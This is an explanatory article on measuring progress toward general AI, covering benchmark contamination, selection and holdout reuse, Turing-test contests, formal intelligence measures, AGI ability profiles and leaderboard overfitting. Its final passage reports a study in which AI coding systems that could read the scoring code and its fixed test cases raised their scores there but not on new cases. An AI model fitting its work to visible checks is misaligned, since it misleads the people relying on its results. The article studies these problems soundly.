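# Measuring progress toward general AI with fixed benchmarks and with unseen tasks

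## What a benchmark is and the two ways it can mislead

A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Each question or task is called an item, and the score is usually the share of items that a system gets right. For example, MMLU consists of 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions, so a system that answers 10,500 of them correctly scores about 75%. MMLU is a fixed benchmark, which means that its items stay the same from one system to the next.

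Most AI systems learn from examples, so the items used to test them must be chosen carefully. A program trained on a thousand labelled photographs of dogs could store the labels, score 100% on those photographs and be useless on the next one. Developers therefore split their data into a training set, which they may use however they like, and a test set, which they keep out of training. The score on the test set estimates how the system will do on further examples of the same kind. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt describes a benchmark as little more than this split plus a competition. He adds that practitioners never followed the underlying statistical theory, which requires keeping the test set locked away. Machine learning researchers put their test sets on the internet, where developers ran model after model against them.

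Benchmarks began as an aid to funding decisions and have since become the main way of judging models, as *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) recounts. A new method now counts as an advance largely if it beats the previous best score. A single result can affect the whole field. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a poor result in 1987 on a speech benchmark from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, contributed to a 25-year shortage of AI funding. The revival came in 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals by a wide margin on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs.

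General AI, also known as artificial general intelligence or AGI, caught on as a term around the turn of the century among researchers who thought their field had narrowed to single tasks such as chess, as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* It still has no settled definition. Some definitions cover anything a person can do at a computer, while others cover most economically valuable work. Under any of them, there are far more relevant tasks than items on any test, so a claim that a system is general is mostly a claim about tasks that are not on the test. The training/test split can't support that claim, because good results on some dog photographs are evidence about how a system will handle other dog photographs, but not about whether it can prepare a tax return.

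Examiners can test people with a small sample of questions because people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others. Mitchell warns that a machine may be unable to do what a person with the same exam score could do. In early 2025, Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reported that models could answer doctoral-level science questions and still miscount the r's in "strawberry".

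### The dilemma

To find out whether this year's best system is more able than last year's, and by how much, testers need to give both the same tasks. But shared tasks become known as developers read them, copies spread across the web, and published scores show which methods work. Anyone can prepare for a known task, so a higher score may reflect preparation rather than greater ability. Testers can avoid this by writing new tasks, but nobody yet knows how hard those are, so 60% on this year's set may be a better or a worse result than 70% on last year's.

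A crude piece of bookkeeping makes the problem plainer:

score = ability − difficulty + preparation

Suppose a score equals ability plus preparation minus difficulty, where preparation is whatever raises the score on these particular items without raising the ability behind them. (Real scores do not add up so neatly, if only because they stop at 100%.) When two systems take the same fixed benchmark, difficulty is the same for both, so the change in score equals the change in ability plus the change in preparation. A rise of ten points could be ten points of ability, or two of ability and eight of preparation. When each system faces its own set of unseen tasks, which neither the system nor its developers could know in advance, there is no preparation to count, so the change in score equals the change in ability minus the change in difficulty. In both cases, the change in ability cannot be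 worked out from the scores alone.

Testers can compare this year's system with last year's by giving both the same new tasks on the same day, provided last year's still runs. They can't use this method to compare either one with a system that its developer withdrew three years ago. The tasks are also new only once, so next year's tester has to start again with another set of unknown difficulty.

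Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that once people have a reason to push a measure up, it stops being a good guide to what it used to measure. This can happen without cheating. A post on Google's policy blog describes how a team in a machine learning competition submits a model, checks its score on the held-out data, adjusts the model and submits again. Each adjustment fits the model a little more closely to that particular data. The leaderboard score keeps rising while the model's true performance stays the same, even if the team never sees a test item. This is a mild case of engineering to the test, which means raising a score without raising the ability it is meant to measure.

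School examinations have both problems. Teachers know the syllabus and keep the old papers, and some of them drill their pupils on little else. A pupil who has memorised a word list for a reading test may do well on it but be unable to use the words anywhere else. Examiners respond by setting a new paper each year. If the average mark then rises from 62 to 66, either the pupils were better or the paper was easier, and we can't tell which from the marks alone. Examiners can repeat a few old questions to put both years' marks on the same scale, but they have to keep those questions secret, or teachers can drill pupils on them too.

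AI benchmarks are, if anything, less reliable than school examinations. A student may have worked through ten past papers, but a language model has trained on a large part of the public web, and its testers usually don't know what that part contained. The training data may include test items or their answers, a problem researchers call contamination. Hardt says the model with the higher score may therefore be like a worse student who crammed harder.

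### An early test without a script

A test can also do without fixed items. The best-known proposal of this kind predates machine learning's benchmarks, which appeared in the late 1950s. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden players and has to say which is which. In the original version the players are a man and a woman, and Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. Later versions of the Turing test use a machine and a person. The interrogator may ask about almost anything. Turing's examples include a request for a sonnet, a chess problem and a sum. The answer he supplied for the sum comes after a thirty-second pause and is wrong by a hundred, as a person's might be. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator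 would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes.

No list of questions exists for such a test, so contestants cannot memorise the answers, but they can study the judges' habits. The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that ran from 1991 to 2019, rewarded them for doing so. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) describes the first round, at which Shieber was a referee. The organisers saw that no program could succeed in open conversation, so they limited each terminal to one topic, chosen by the contestant, and forbade the judges "trickery or guile". Joseph Weintraub chose "whimsical conversation", a topic that allowed his program to echo the judge's words or wander off the point. Five of the ten judges took the program for a person, and it won. Three judges took a woman who knew a great deal about Shakespeare for a computer.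 When Shieber asked Weintraub how he would unmask his own program, Weintraub suggested typing gibberish to see whether the program repeated it later, but the rules did not allow this.

That contest's restrictions made it an easy target, but lifting them did not end the tricks. In *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating*, Hutchens (1996) explained how he built an entry for an unrestricted round. Although he could not have known any of the questions beforehand, he prepared by collecting the transcripts of all the earlier contests and noting how judges tried to expose programs, for example with arithmetic questions and nonsense words. He wrote witty replies to these in advance. He also found that programs most often gave themselves away by repeating themselves word for word, so he made sure his never did. He allowed himself one month, reasoning that if so little work could beat programs that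 had taken years, the contest was at fault. His program won the 1996 prize.

Results from different years cannot be compared either. In 1991 the judges were members of the public with no special knowledge of computers, and each conversation lasted about seven minutes. In 1995 the judges all came from the computer industry and could ask whatever they liked, and Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse. The test had become harder. The programs themselves are unlikely to have got worse in four years, especially as Weintraub's won both times. Later rounds allowed anything from five to 25 minutes, and the last one dropped the human players. It is just as easy to mistake poor results in a contest for a lack of progress in the field. After the 1991 contest its organiser declared that little progress had been made in 25 years. Shieber replied with an imaginary prize for human-powered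 flight, founded in 1492 and won each year by whoever wore the biggest springs on his shoes. That contest would not have shown real progress towards flight for centuries.

Modern experiments are far more careful but still have the same difficulty. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges talk for five minutes to a person and an AI system side by side. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a slangy, introverted young person, passed for the human in 73% of games. Meta's LLaMa-3.1, with the same persona, managed 45% when undergraduates judged and 65% when paid online workers did. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, went from 18% to 27% between the same two groups. All six of the systems and prompt settings did better with the online workers. The online workers were probably easier to fool, though the instructions to the models differed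 slightly between the two studies. Even this tentative conclusion is possible only because both groups judged some of the same systems.

Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025), in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, followed Turing's instructions more closely and got nearly the opposite result: only one participant mistook the language model for a person. Participants took more than five minutes to decide, and the researchers suspect that shorter time limits explain the earlier passes. They may be right, but their model appears to have been the older GPT-4, so the difference could also come from the model or the judges.

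### Who relies on the answer, and how sharp the choice is

The two errors affect some users of benchmark scores more than others. A forecaster who extrapolates a trend needs scores that mean the same thing over several years. A constant amount of preparation for the test would distort the trend little, but growing preparation or drifting task difficulty looks like a change in the pace of progress.

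A developer deciding whether to release a system needs to know what it can do now, much more than how it compares with the models of 2023. The main worry is then that test results may not reflect how the system performs in the real world. David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Science News that the benchmark results companies report are reasonable for comparing models but reveal little about their real-world abilities. Developers also use test results to guide their work, so the people reading the results are often the same people tuning systems to the test.

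Regulators arguably have the hardest task. Some government policies already refer to AGI, and Mitchell told Scientific American that a different definition could change how such a policy applies. If a legal duty begins at a certain score, regulators need a test whose scores are comparable from year to year and whose tasks are unseen, so that a company can't avoid the duty by preparing for the test.

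Tests vary in how much developers know about them beforehand and in how well their difficulty is established. MMLU is almost entirely predictable, and many systems have taken it, so a new score is easy to compare with earlier ones. A school exam has new questions each year but keeps to a familiar syllabus and style. The AI researcher François Chollet sets a stricter standard, requiring that test items be unknown to the developers as well as to the system. Making a test more predictable doesn't always make its scores easier to compare. The first Loebner contest let entrants choose their own topics, which made it more predictable, yet its scores couldn't be compared with any others, so a better design could have improved it in both respects.

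How much precision a tester needs also depends on the claim. Hardt reports that models which do better on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, generally do better on ImageNet too. The ranking held even when researchers trained the same model designs from scratch on ImageNot, a set of noisy web images built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, but the accuracy figures did not carry over. A fixed, public benchmark therefore remained reliable for ranking models through nearly a decade of fierce competition, though it was never reliable for measuring how good a model is. Rankings of language models are less dependable, because each model has trained on different and largely unknown data, and a ranking may now partly reflect which models had seen more of the test.

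## Deciding what the score should stand for

A tester has to decide what a score stands for before judging whether practice counts as engineering to the test. Suppose a developer trains a system on a million tax returns, and it then does well on a test of new ones. If the score stands for skill at tax returns, the training was a good way to raise it, but if it stands for the ability to pick up unfamiliar work, most of the rise comes from preparation rather than from that ability.

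AI researchers have mostly let a benchmark score stand for skill at a particular task. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2012) write in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet* that the public does the same, seeing chess or the quiz show Jeopardy! as milestones for AI, although such specific tasks are a poor gauge of a machine's intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. Several researchers have tried to define something broader for a score to measure.

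### Performance in every computable environment

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed dozens of informal definitions of intelligence into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins the coins if the guess is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is always to guess one, but an intelligent agent would notice if they were biased and change its guess.

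They took "wide range" literally and included every environment that a computer program can describe, provided its rewards never add up to more than 1. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all these environments. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen universal computer, the reference machine. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so an environment with a 5-bit description counts about a million times as much as one with a 25-bit description.

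The weights have to shrink because infinitely many equal weights would not add up to a finite total. Legg and Hutter gave more complex environments smaller weights to favour agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people show this preference when they continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to simplicity.

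Deep Blue gets a very low score on this measure because chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue gets little reward in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and some of those run forever without giving an answer. No general procedure can identify all of them (the halting problem). Legg and Hutter accepted this. They were offering a definition, and suggested that a practical test could estimate the score from a random sample of environments.

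Legg and Veness (2011) built such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and used each one as an environment. They discarded any program that exceeded 1,000 computing steps in a single turn. Random sampling produces short programs more often than long ones, so the scores needed no separate weighting. Most agents were tested on 10,000 programs. In runs of 100,000 turns, the learning agents ranked in the order the researchers expected, with MC-AIXI, the most sophisticated, in first place. However, MC-AIXI learned slowly and did not rank first in shorter runs.

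This kind of sampling almost removes the need to choose between tasks developers already know and tasks of unknown difficulty. Next year's tester can draw new programs that no developer has seen, and their average difficulty will match this year's, apart from sampling error, because they come from the same source. Legg and Veness reduced that error when comparing two agents by giving both the same programs.

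Developers could still prepare for the source. Legg and Veness point out that if the reference machine resembled Lisp, a programming language built around lists, environments with a list structure would carry more weight, and the quickest way to raise a score would be to make the agent good at lists.

The choice of machine also affects how agents rank. Legg and Hutter knew this but hoped it would matter little. Changing the machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two machines. That difference is small compared with the complexity of a very long string. But K is in the exponent of the weights, so a 100-bit translation program can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

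Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how heavily the score can depend on the choice of reference machine. Suppose an agent always presses the left button, and an environment behaves normally until the agent presses anything else, then never gives any reward again. One can design a reference machine on which this environment has such a short program that it dominates the sum, so the agent scores close to the maximum. The same method works for any policy that a program can carry out. It can also push AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on the original machine, close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

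Nobody would choose such a contrived machine, and Legg and Veness got similar results after making small changes to theirs. But they started from only one machine, and no one has found a principled way to pick the right one. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considered admitting only machines that short programs can translate to and from a standard machine, and found that this just moves the choice to the standard machine. A tester could publish a machine and stick to it, which would make the scores comparable, but they would describe performance on that machine's environments.

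Those environments also probably have little to do with human work. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, proposed a test for subjects of any kind. An examiner could stop it at any time, and its estimate would improve the longer it ran. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues later tried a related test on people and machines, using very small environments. Legg and Veness report that people did no better than a simple textbook learning algorithm, and suspect that the environments' random patterns suited algorithms better than people. They may well be right, but a test on which people do no better than a textbook algorithm is not much use for finding out whether a machine can do what people do.

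Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, objects that the weights give easy tasks most of the influence. He would first decide how much each level of difficulty should count. He would define a task's difficulty by the complexity of its solution, because a very complex environment can still give full reward whatever the agent does, in which case doing nothing solves it.

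His model is the C-test, an earlier set of letter-sequence puzzles whose difficulty he and a colleague had calculated from the complexity of each sequence. People solved fewer puzzles as the calculated difficulty rose. A tester who could calculate difficulty this way for other tasks would know how hard a new item was before anyone had tried it. But the calculation takes a great deal of computing. Legg and Veness estimated that it would take more than two trillion program runs for a single 15-symbol program.

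### How efficiently a system learns

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, thinks the search for a universal scale of intelligence is a mistake. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A very fit person can run, swim and climb, but that fitness would be useless on Venus. Human thinking is specialised too. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points, and much worse at finding the longest one. He therefore wants to measure intelligence only over tasks that matter to people, using human intelligence as the reference point.

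Within that range, Chollet separates skill from the ability to acquire skill. When a person plays chess well, we can infer a general ability to learn, because nobody is born knowing chess. The inference fails for a machine, because its developers can produce skill by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. Chollet gives the example of a program that stores a vast number of situations from a video game, each with a suitable response, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited data, such a program could master any video game without getting better at other games.

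OpenAI Five, a system that played a restricted version of the game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns what it knows and what it experiences into new skills. Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

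and the system's intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the chosen range, weighted by how much the tester values each. Generalisation difficulty runs from 0 to 1. It is 0 if the simplest program that handles the practice examples also passes the test, and it rises as the solution departs further from what the practice and the system's starting knowledge supply. Priors are the share of the solution that the system holds before it starts. Experience is the relevant new information it receives along the way, and if a slow learner needs the same information ten times, it counts each time.

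Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task whose generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs 0.5 units of experience and the other needs 1.1, dividing difficulty by the sum of priors and experience gives 0.6/0.6 = 1 for the first and 0.6/1.2 = 0.5 for the second, so the faster learner gets twice the score.

In practice nobody can fill in these numbers. Chollet defines all three quantities through the lengths of shortest programs, so his formula runs into the same halting problem as Legg and Hutter's. Its practical value lies in the requirements that he draws from it for a benchmark:

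- Its designers should say what range of tasks it covers, and show that success on it predicts success on real tasks in that range.
- Different researchers who test the same system should reach the same result.
- Neither the system nor its developers should know any of the test tasks in advance.
- Its designers should measure, or at least describe, how far the test tasks depart from what a system could have practised.
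- Developers should not be able to buy a better score with unlimited practice data.
- Its designers should list all the knowledge that the tasks assume.
- It should be fair to people and machines alike, which means assuming only knowledge that people are born with and requiring no more practice than a person could manage.

It would be very hard to tailor a system to a benchmark that met all of these conditions. But the benchmark's scores would also be hard to compare, because tasks that nobody knows in advance have no past results. Chollet admits that his own first attempt, the original ARC-AGI test, had no measure of how much generalisation its tasks demanded.

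He also recommends comparing only systems with similar priors, because measuring prior knowledge exactly is impractical. A strict reading of this advice would seem to rule out nearly every comparison between a person and a large language model, and many between language models whose training data are secret.

Learning efficiency may also be the wrong thing to measure. A firm that needs its accounts done does not care how many examples the system needed, and Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when the task itself is the goal. If general AI means doing most economically valuable work, a company might in principle get there by training a system for one occupation after another, even if that system would do badly on his measure. But efficiency matters when the work changes. A system that learns efficiently could adapt to a new tax code from the text and a few examples, whereas one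 that relies on extensive training for each occupation would have to be retrained.

### A profile of human abilities

Psychologists have spent a century sorting human abilities, and some AI researchers have borrowed the result. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. For its list of abilities it turns to the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence with a general factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory abilities and arranged the rest into ten domains. Each is worth ten points, and 100 points means AGI. The scores they published in October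 2025 were:

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

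A third of the 30-point rise comes from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero. The profile is more informative than the total because it shows which abilities improved and which did not.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the fixed list of domains comes from an existing theory, so nobody can quietly drop the ones on which a system fails. The same paper notes that the definition requires coverage of all the domains but does not require a system to transfer what it knows to new conditions. Because developers know the ten domains, they could reach a high total by training a system for each one. Chollet's measure is designed to discount skill gained this way.

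Adapting human tests adds a further risk. Legg and Hutter warned that intelligence tests are designed on the assumption that the test taker is not a collection of special-purpose programs written for those very questions. The theory also describes how abilities go together in people, and the table suggests that they go together differently in machines. GPT-5 has full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a combination that in a person would indicate a rare neurological condition.

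Totals on a scale from 0 to 100 depend on the weights, which are a choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system that cannot retain anything from one session to the next loses only ten points for it. The total also depends on how the scores are combined. The equal-weight total is in effect an ordinary average, whereas a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, would give both models zero because each has at least one score of zero.

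*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement. A perfect reasoner without a body could score at most 50% on this measure, but might score 100% under Hendrycks and colleagues' weighting. None of these weightings is obviously wrong, so anyone comparing two totals should first check that the weights were the same. Even reports of the same result can differ slightly. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) puts GPT-5's total at 58%, while the domain scores in the table add up to 57%.

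Google DeepMind published its own profile on 16 March 2026. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems in terms of human cognitive abilities drawn from psychology and neuroscience. Its co-author Shane Legg had proposed a measure almost two decades earlier that was meant not to depend on humans. The company's announcement, as reposted on the blog rayscuration (2026), describes ten abilities, including perception, attention, memory, reasoning and learning.

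The table above has no separate domain for learning, which the announcement describes as acquiring new knowledge through experience and instruction. Giving learning its own domain brings the profile closer to Chollet's idea, at least if the tests measure how a system learns something new during the test itself. Those tests did not yet exist when the framework appeared. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) launched a public competition on the data-science site Kaggle to build them.

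### Whether any test can show generality

Some critics think all these efforts aim at something no benchmark can deliver. Raji and colleagues (2021) argued this in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. After several rooms of oddly sorted objects, he opens a door marked "Everything Else" and finds himself outdoors. In their view, influential benchmarks such as ImageNet resemble that museum because they are particular collections, put together for particular reasons, which the field treats as measures of general progress, and making them larger would not solve the problem.

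A perfect score on a finite list of questions can't prove that a system is general, because a machine could get one by looking up the answers in a table and be unable to do anything else. Legg and Hutter describe the same difficulty with tests of randomness. Statisticians check whether a sequence is random by looking for many patterns, and anyone who knows those patterns can construct a regular sequence that passes.

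Legg and Hutter thought researchers should keep the strong definition, accept that testing for it has limits, and look for better tests. The answer table is also much less of a threat when the questions are unseen, because nobody can fill it in for questions that a tester draws at random after the system is finished. If the system gets those questions right, luck and memorised answers are poor explanations.

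The conclusions a tester can draw from a score depend on where the questions came from. Suppose a tester draws 100 jobs at random from last month's work at a group of accounting firms, and a system that could not have seen them completes 80. That is good evidence that the system would have completed about 80% of all that month's jobs at those firms, give or take eight points. It is weaker evidence about next year's accounting jobs, which may be different, and no evidence about legal drafting. To draw conclusions about other kinds of work, the tester would need evidence that machines that do well at accounting also do well at those. Examiners have similar evidence for people, who tend to do well on other cognitive tests if they do well on one.

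This reply gives up some of what people want from a test of general AI, because the sceptics are right that nobody has a list of all the tasks people can do from which to draw a random sample. But their argument doesn't rule out limited claims, or using a test to show that a system is *not* general, which takes far fewer questions. Hendrycks and colleagues needed only one of their ten domains to establish that GPT-5 fell short of their definition, since it scored zero for storing long-term memories and would have failed even with full marks in the other nine.

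## How systems get fitted to a fixed test

Even a modest claim, such as one about a month of accounting jobs, holds only if nobody has fitted the system to the particular questions on the test. This can happen in four main ways, most of which require no dishonesty. The training data may have included the test items. The developers may have tried many versions of the system and kept the one that scored best. They may have trained it on thousands of tasks that resemble the test. Or they may have chosen which results to publish, sometimes after seeing more of the test than their competitors could.

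### Test items in the training data

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* sets three conditions for treating a score as an estimate of how a system will do on new examples. The items must be independent samples from a single source, there must be enough of them, and they must be independent of the system. Contamination breaks the last condition, usually by accident. People copy published items into code repositories, papers and forum posts, and developers collect those copies with other web text as training data. Developers can search for exact copies and delete them, but the search will miss translated or reworded items.

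Suppose a model could answer 70% of questions like those in MMLU and has memorised the answers to a tenth of the actual ones. It gets that tenth right, plus 70% of the rest, and scores 73%. A weaker model that could answer only 40% would score 46% with the same amount of memorisation. Contamination therefore tends to help weak models more than strong ones, which makes the gap between them look smaller than it is. Real memorisation is less uniform than this, and researchers have to test models on newly written questions to find out how much it affects scores.

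A developer could of course train on the test set deliberately. The resulting score might look just like an accidental one.

### Keeping the version with the best score

Developers usually train many versions of a system with different settings and data, run them all on a benchmark and keep the one that scores highest. This is ordinary engineering, but it raises the winning score even if no version was trained on any of the test items.

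Suppose ten versions of a system would each answer 70% of an endless supply of similar questions correctly. On a test of 100 items, some will score above 70% and others below by chance. The standard error, which is the typical size of these chance differences, is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or about 4.6 percentage points. The highest of ten independent results is on average 1.54 standard errors above the true value, so the best version should score about 77%. It is no better than the other nine, and would probably score about 70% on a new set of items. With 1,000 items, the standard error is only about 1.4 points and the expected best score is about 72%.

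These figures assume that the versions make their errors independently, which is unlikely because versions of one model share most of their training and tend to miss the same questions. If the items happen to suit one version, they probably suit the others too, so the scores differ less by luck and the developer gains less by choosing the highest. If the versions' errors have correlation r, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it.

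| Versions tried | 100 items, independent errors | 100 items, correlation 0.75 | 1,000 items, independent errors | 1,000 items, correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 10 | 77% | 74% | 72% | 71% |
| 100 | 81% | 76% | 74% | 72% |

Correlation doesn't make the test more accurate. All ten versions may still score four points too high because the items suited them all, but trying more versions doesn't increase that shared error.

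In practice some versions really are better than others, and selection helps find them. If true accuracies vary around 70% with a standard deviation of two points, the highest-scoring of ten versions on a 100-item test should score nearly 78%, again assuming independent errors, but its true accuracy would be only about 71%. On 1,000 items the winner would score about 74% and have a true accuracy of between 72% and 73%. Selecting on the larger test therefore yields a better version, with a score much closer to its true accuracy.

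### Using the same test again and again

A developer who tests ten versions chosen in advance and picks the best can use a standard statistical correction for that choice. The correction fails when test results influence which versions the developer builds next. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) explain why in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If a system is independent of the test items, its score will probably be close to its true accuracy. A system that has been changed in response to earlier scores is no longer independent of the items, because different items would have given different scores and led to a different system.

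Their argument limits how much of the guarantee survives. If a developer has asked 20 yes-or-no questions about the test set, such as whether a change raised the score, there are 2^20, or about a million, possible sets of answers. Each could have led to a different system, so the guarantee has to cover all of those systems. If the chance of a badly misleading score was one in a billion for a system chosen beforehand, the developer can now be sure only that it is below about one in a thousand. After 30 questions, the guarantee is gone. This is the worst case, and the true risk may be far lower, but the standard theory no longer rules out a misleading score.

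Dwork and colleagues also showed the damage in a simulation. They generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random numbers and a label chosen by the equivalent of a coin toss. The numbers could not predict the label, so no program could have a true accuracy above 50%. They put half the examples in a training set and half in a test set, then followed a common procedure. They looked for numbers that seemed to go with the label in the training set, kept those that showed the same tendency in the test set, and had the 500 strongest vote on each example. The resulting program appeared to be right more than 63% of the time on both sets. Many of the useless numbers had passed the check on the test set by chance, and combining 500 of them added their small flukes together, even though using the test set only to check each number looks like good practice.

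The problem disappeared when the analyst could consult the test set only through a program called Thresholdout. If the training and test figures roughly agree, the program confirms the result. Otherwise, it returns the test figure with random noise added. The analyst therefore learns too little about the particular test items to fit much to them.

Years of reuse have harmed some benchmarks less than is theoretically possible. Model rankings on ImageNet, and each model's relative improvement over earlier ones, carried over to ImageNot, according to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Developers may have mostly made changes that were good for reasons unrelated to the test, or competing models may have made such similar errors that selecting the highest scorer did little to fit models to the test. Neither explanation would prevent overfitting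 to a small test that a developer consults every day.

### Practising on look-alike tasks

A system can also become too well adapted to a kind of task without ever seeing the test items. This happens when a developer studies what the test looks like, writes or generates thousands of similar tasks, and trains the system on them, as some have done with synthetic puzzles for ARC-AGI.

Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2011) named the wider problem "evaluation overfitting" in *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*. It occurs when an algorithm does well in a test but not across the range of conditions the test is supposed to represent, which they call the target distribution. They study reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards. Its tests are usually simulators that anyone can run, so a developer can produce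 unlimited practice data. But if the developer has fitted the learning method itself to one simulator, fresh data from that simulator will not show that the program works only there.

In Mountain Car, a standard test, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Researchers already know the best way to drive the car, so a program with that solution built in would beat every program that learns, though it learns nothing. Researchers still get meaningful results from Mountain Car if they make an honest effort to ignore what they know. However, Whiteson and colleagues point out that even well-meaning researchers let such knowledge influence their design choices, usually unintentionally.

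Systems can also be fitted to a test whose questions change all the time. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website that opened in 2023. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site uses these votes to rate each model, allowing for the strength of its opponents. Leaving ties aside, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their contests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warned that models could overfit to the formats and subjects popular with the site's users.

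In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how much a developer could gain from Arena's data. They examined about 197,000 prompts that the site had sent to their own models and found that 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January 2025. They then gave three copies of a small language model equal amounts of further training. Examples from Arena made up 0%, 30% or 70% of the training data, and the rest was a general mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and other languages. They tested the resulting models on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, using GPT-4o to judge the answers against those of a model from Meta.

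| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the MMLU score stayed about the same or fell slightly. The developers had made little effort to tune these models, so a company with more data might gain more. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena's operators object that ArenaHard is a fixed test with an AI judge and no human votes, so it can't show that anyone would gain 112% on the live site. This is a fair objection to the 112% figure. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings have a 98.6% correlation with the site's, but a correlation found among models not trained on Arena data may be weaker for models that were. The experiment still shows that training on prompts from one source can greatly improve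 results on other prompts from that source, with almost no gain on a different kind of test.

### Choosing what to report, and who gets to practise

A developer that has run twenty benchmarks can publish only the five with the best results, the score from the best of several runs, or a score that depends on software written for that test. Each published figure may be correct, but readers can't see the results it was chosen from. Leaving results out is a choice, but people often make it for innocent reasons such as lack of space, and a company that breaks no rule may not consider it cheating.

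Privileged access to a test gives some developers an advantage. They may see test items early, as in the dispute over OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath mathematics problems, or they may see the scoring program. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) measured the effect of seeing the scoring program on three AI systems that write and improve signal-processing programs. When the systems could read the scoring code, including its fixed test cases, their average score on those cases rose by 0.093, but on new kinds of signal and noise it rose by only 0.009. On the new kinds, one system gained 0.066 and the other two each scored 0.020 lower than without access. Three runs per setting is thin evidence, but the mixed result makes sense because scoring code explains the task, which can lead to a better program, and also reveals the cases on which the program will be scored.

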